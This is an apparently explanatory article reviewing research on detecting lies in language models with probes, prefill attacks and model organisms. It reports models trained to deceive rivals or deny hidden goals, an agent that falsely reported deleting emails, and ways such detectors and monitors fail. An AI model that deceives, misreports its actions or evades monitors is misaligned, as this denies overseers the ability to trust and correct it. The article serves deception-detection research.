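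Jayabahu used rewards to train a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the model's final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. Fitting on both requires w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ to be positive, which rules out a probe that follows the prescribed answer.

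The score of 0.006 means that the probe ranks the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse. If the model had stopped representing the truth, the score would be near 0.5. The reversal follows from the labels. On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer have identical labels, so fitting a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" produces the same probe. The AUROC measures how often a trial labelled 1 outscores a trial labelled 0. On rival trials, the two sets of labels are opposite, which reverses every comparison, so the two AUROCs must add up to one for any model or layer. A probe that scores 0.006 for the truth scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

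Aliasing makes this reversal possible but not inevitable. In the models whose final-layer readings were reversed, ally-fitted probes often read the bit correctly at earlier layers. Ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two other models, which never learned the game properly and gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. An overseer with only ally trials can't tell which case applies, so they don't know whether to reverse the score.

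### A new probe for every condition

Fitting a new probe for each prompt or model creates another problem when researchers compare them. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, 15 differently worded instructions about rivals, without changing its weights. Jayabahu kept the probe from one wording fixed, or *frozen*, and also refitted a probe for each of the other 14 on that wording's ally trials.

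The refitted probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 across wordings, which would suggest that some wordings made the model hide the truth. The frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The two disagreed most on a wording where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both had scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, so the usual validation gave no reason to prefer either.

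Freezing a probe isn't always better. Jayabahu fitted probes on both kinds of trial in the original game, then applied them unchanged to a version where the model had to work out the bit. The score fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000.

### What the recovered bit is evidence of

The successful probe had advantages that an overseer may lack. It used 700 examples, compared with roughly 350 for the ally-fitted probe, and Jayabahu didn't compare the two with equal numbers of examples. It also needed correctly labelled rival trials, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying doesn't have.

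The game is also very simple. The answer is a single token, and the prompt states the bit, so the probe might be reading a copy carried forward from the prompt. In the harder version, the model has to infer the bit from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. The probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe reads something the network has computed. But the two models with this pattern deceived rivals in only 55% and 64% of trials, so the main result has not been tested on a fact that a reliable deceiver has inferred.

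A probe can also read a fact from a representation that the model doesn't act on. The reward-trained model must use the bit somewhere, because it can't reliably give the opposite answer without it. But when Jayabahu pushed the activations along the direction that the successful probe reads, at most 2 of 1,000 false answers became true. Christiano and colleagues counted a fact as knowledge only if part of the computation tracks it and improves the predictions. A probe's accuracy establishes only that part of the computation tracks the fact.

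### Probes that detect an instruction

Many deception probes follow a recipe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). As *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes it, researchers feed the model the same simple factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They leave out the statement's last five tokens so the probe can't use whether the statement turns out to be true. The probe can then learn only which instruction the model received.

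These probes did well on strategic deception they had not been trained on, such as concealing insider trading, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. The original study reported that they caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the alarm threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

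Models told to lie don't always do so, so labeling examples by the instruction differs from labeling them by whether the model lied. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that models gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of cases where the prompt told them to lie. If they never lied when told to be honest, the two labels would agree on only about 80% to 86% of the examples. We can tell which label the probe follows from the examples where they disagree. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the probe separated honest replies from successful lies with an AUROC of 0.998, and from failed lies, where the model answered correctly despite the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.999. It evidently detected the instruction, or an intention that the instruction produced, whether or not the model then made a false statement.

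Natarajan and colleagues tried the standard probing recipe on ten datasets and got an average AUROC of 0.689. Scores ranged from 0.984, when the model lied in a persuasion game, to 0.374, when its role pressured it to contradict facts it knew. In one of the latter cases, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and admitted a damaging fact. The probe flagged this truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. This resembles Jayabahu's reversal, although nobody has shown that aliasing caused it. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

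Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probe variants and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. The best single wording raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels. In a fairer check on synthetic data, where the type of deception was known in advance, the probe matched to that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

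### Failures to transfer

Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on part of each of the ten test datasets, and these probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the labels, and the standard probe was using the wrong part of them. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.606 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.706 and 0.874 on two insider-trading tests. Probes trained on the test domains scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The role-play probe appeared to rely on surface features of its training data.

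Training probes on more varied text can prevent some of these failures. Kumar's probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary text but did much worse when the model wrote like a pirate or in slang, dropping to chance in the largest model, which had 27 billion parameters. After Kumar added four writing styles to the training data, probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on four other styles in the two models tested. Probes transferred less well between kinds of deception. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on simple factual lies scored 0.147, well below the chance level of 0.5, on cases where the model contradicted its own belief under pressure.

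Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, tests detectors on several kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one kind as a wrong answer to a question that the model otherwise gets right, and another as telling a user with harmful intentions that it doesn't know the answer. In Cooney and colleagues' summary of the results, probes and a classifier based on the model's replies to follow-up questions both performed near chance in many settings.

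That summary uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on the alarm threshold. If every reply in a new setting scores higher than before, an old threshold can flag all of them, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50% even if every lie still scores higher than every honest reply. This may partly explain why Natarajan and colleagues could report an AUROC of 0.984 on one Liars' Bench dataset. An overseer needs a threshold that works before it has any labelled lies from the new setting, so balanced accuracy, though less flattering, is closer to the actual task.

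### How many alarms would be right?

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on agents doing everyday work in simulated apps. The nine models faced pressures such as corrupted files, query limits and messages from an apparent authority. The agents never had to lie, since they could always report what had gone wrong. A judge model compared each agent's report with the log of its actions. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. The judge found deception in about 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's.

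Zhang and colleagues built the probes by replaying the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and reading its activations. On 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained a false claim, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. The share it caught depended heavily on the threshold. The last column below is calculated by assuming that the false-alarm rate applies to whole runs and that one run in 1,000 is deceptive.

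| False alarms per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 2.0% |

If one run in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 runs would include 100 deceptive ones. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest runs, the probe would catch 57 of them but also flag 1,998 of the 99,900 honest runs, so only about 3% of its alarms would be right. Tightening the threshold to 1% would lower that share further, because it halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the catches. These catch rates are rough, since the test included only 37 deceptive runs. Those made up 11% of the test's runs, and at that rate about 78% of the alarms at the 2% threshold would be right. A benchmark where deception is common therefore makes a detector look far more useful than it would be where deception is rare.

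The real share of alarms that are right could be lower, because the rates are per turn and a run averages 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs. If the AUROC of 0.979 was computed over whole runs, it rules out a rate that high, because a probe that catches 56.8% of deceptive runs can't reach that AUROC if it flags more than about 5% of honest ones. At 5%, about 1% of alarms would be right.

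An overseer could still use such a probe to decide which runs to read. Reading 2,055 flagged runs to find 57 deceptive ones is much less work than reading 100,000. But neither a flag nor the absence of one would prove whether the model had lied.

Also, this probe measures GLM-4.7-Flash, not the deceiving model. GLM-4.7-Flash receives the same transcript any other monitor could read, so its probe doesn't count as an extra sensor.

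### Questioning a model or reading it

An alternative to reading a model's activations is to ask it better questions. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model, each of which used a secret while denying that it had one. The first gave hints about a secret word such as "gold". The second followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the third answered as if every user were a woman (or, in another version, a man). A smaller language model, told what kind of secret to look for, acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret.

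The best questioning methods are *prefill attacks*, in which the researchers write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's next message, where its training in secrecy may not apply. These methods gave the auditor success rates above 90% for the encoded instructions and the user's gender.

The internal methods translated activations from a middle layer into readable form. One, the *logit lens*, lists the words the network would be most likely to produce if it generated its output from that layer. Another uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into features people can often describe. Both helped the auditor in the same two settings, but less than prefill attacks did. In the secret-word setting, none of the methods worked well when the auditor asked a direct question.

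Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, so its activations during the refusal may contain no trace of the secret. The internal methods had more to detect when ordinary requests made the model use the secret. What the model is doing during a reading matters more than where the overseer reads, so the choice of question is part of the measurement even when the evidence comes from inside the model.

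The internal methods looked better in an earlier draft because Cywiński and colleagues had trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret in general and made the secret word unrealistically easy for the internal methods to find. This flaw in the test models would not have been visible from success rates alone.

### Do the test models lie?

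A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. They can use it to test detectors against known answers, provided that it has the belief they attribute to it. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, might have come to believe that it is green, or might have learned a reflex that involves no belief. A lie detector should react only in the first case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, which makes a detector's successes and failures on these models hard to interpret.

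They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief, and checked that the models also used it elsewhere. One model believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine word endings when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when the user asks directly about gender, it denies having any information.

Three detectors that don't read a model's reasoning had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the new models. A judge that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models that reveal their beliefs in their reasoning.

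To certify that a test model is lying, researchers have to show what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Their test sets can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the same trade-off. A model that reveals its belief as soon as someone asks is too easy a test, but if training stops it from ever showing the belief, nobody can confirm that the belief is there. Researchers can avoid this problem by using beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as beliefs about French grammar, but this works only for some subjects.

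A model organism can be unrepresentative in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that it should keep the original model's general abilities, since we can learn little about a capable model from a damaged one. The paper's review of earlier work found that researchers regularly measured whether the intended behaviour appeared, but seldom whether the activations still looked natural, which matters most for probing.

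### The same denial from two models

The most encouraging result so far comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), whose probes succeeded in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had done badly. The team trained them on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicted something established earlier in the conversation or, in some cases, a well-known fact. The strongest probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

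In one test, two models each deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one was trained to have it, so its denial is a lie and the other's is true. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same form, so no monitor that reads only the text could tell which model is lying. The probe, which reads the models' activations, separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false-alarm rate.

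The result is also relevant to the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. The training labels came from cases that anyone could check against the transcript or common knowledge, and the probe transferred to cases that nobody could check that way. A probe that had learned only to spot contradictions in the text would have failed on the second set. Hollinsworth and colleagues could score the test because they knew which goal each model had been trained to pursue, but an overseer won't know about a goal that arose unnoticed. False alarms also remain a problem. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie, about 3% of this probe's alarms would be right.

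### Lies that nobody requested

In most of these experiments, researchers picked a fact or goal and trained the model to deny it, often with hundreds or thousands of similar examples. Such training may leave a compact trace that a probe can find. A spontaneous lie has no standard wording and may depend on what the model is trying to achieve at the time. Cywiński and colleagues caution that secrets acquired over several stages of ordinary training may also be spread more widely through the network than those they instilled in a single run.

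Direct comparisons of how well detectors catch requested and spontaneous lies have found gaps of different sizes. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on lies prompted by an added instruction, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous ones. At its working threshold, it flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. The lies it missed were subtle, so the study doesn't conclude that the detector is broken.

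Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a smaller gap in another 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, while probes trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.999 on instructed ones. The directions inside the model that separated each kind of lie from honest replies were partly alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. But probes trained on instructed lies couldn't be used to identify the kind of spontaneous deception, and correctly classified only 16% of the fabrications.

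Luikham's comparison suggests training probes on spontaneous lies where possible. Even then, a probe may later stop working, because further training of the model can degrade it, whether or not anyone intends this.

Collecting the lies also requires recognising them. Luikham used a language model to label the spontaneous replies, and a person who checked a sample of ratings from the same judge agreed with it 82% to 85% of the time. The judge could recognise lies because each prompt stated the truth. Without that information, a lie that fooled the judge would be labelled honest, and a probe that detected it would be scored as raising a false alarm.
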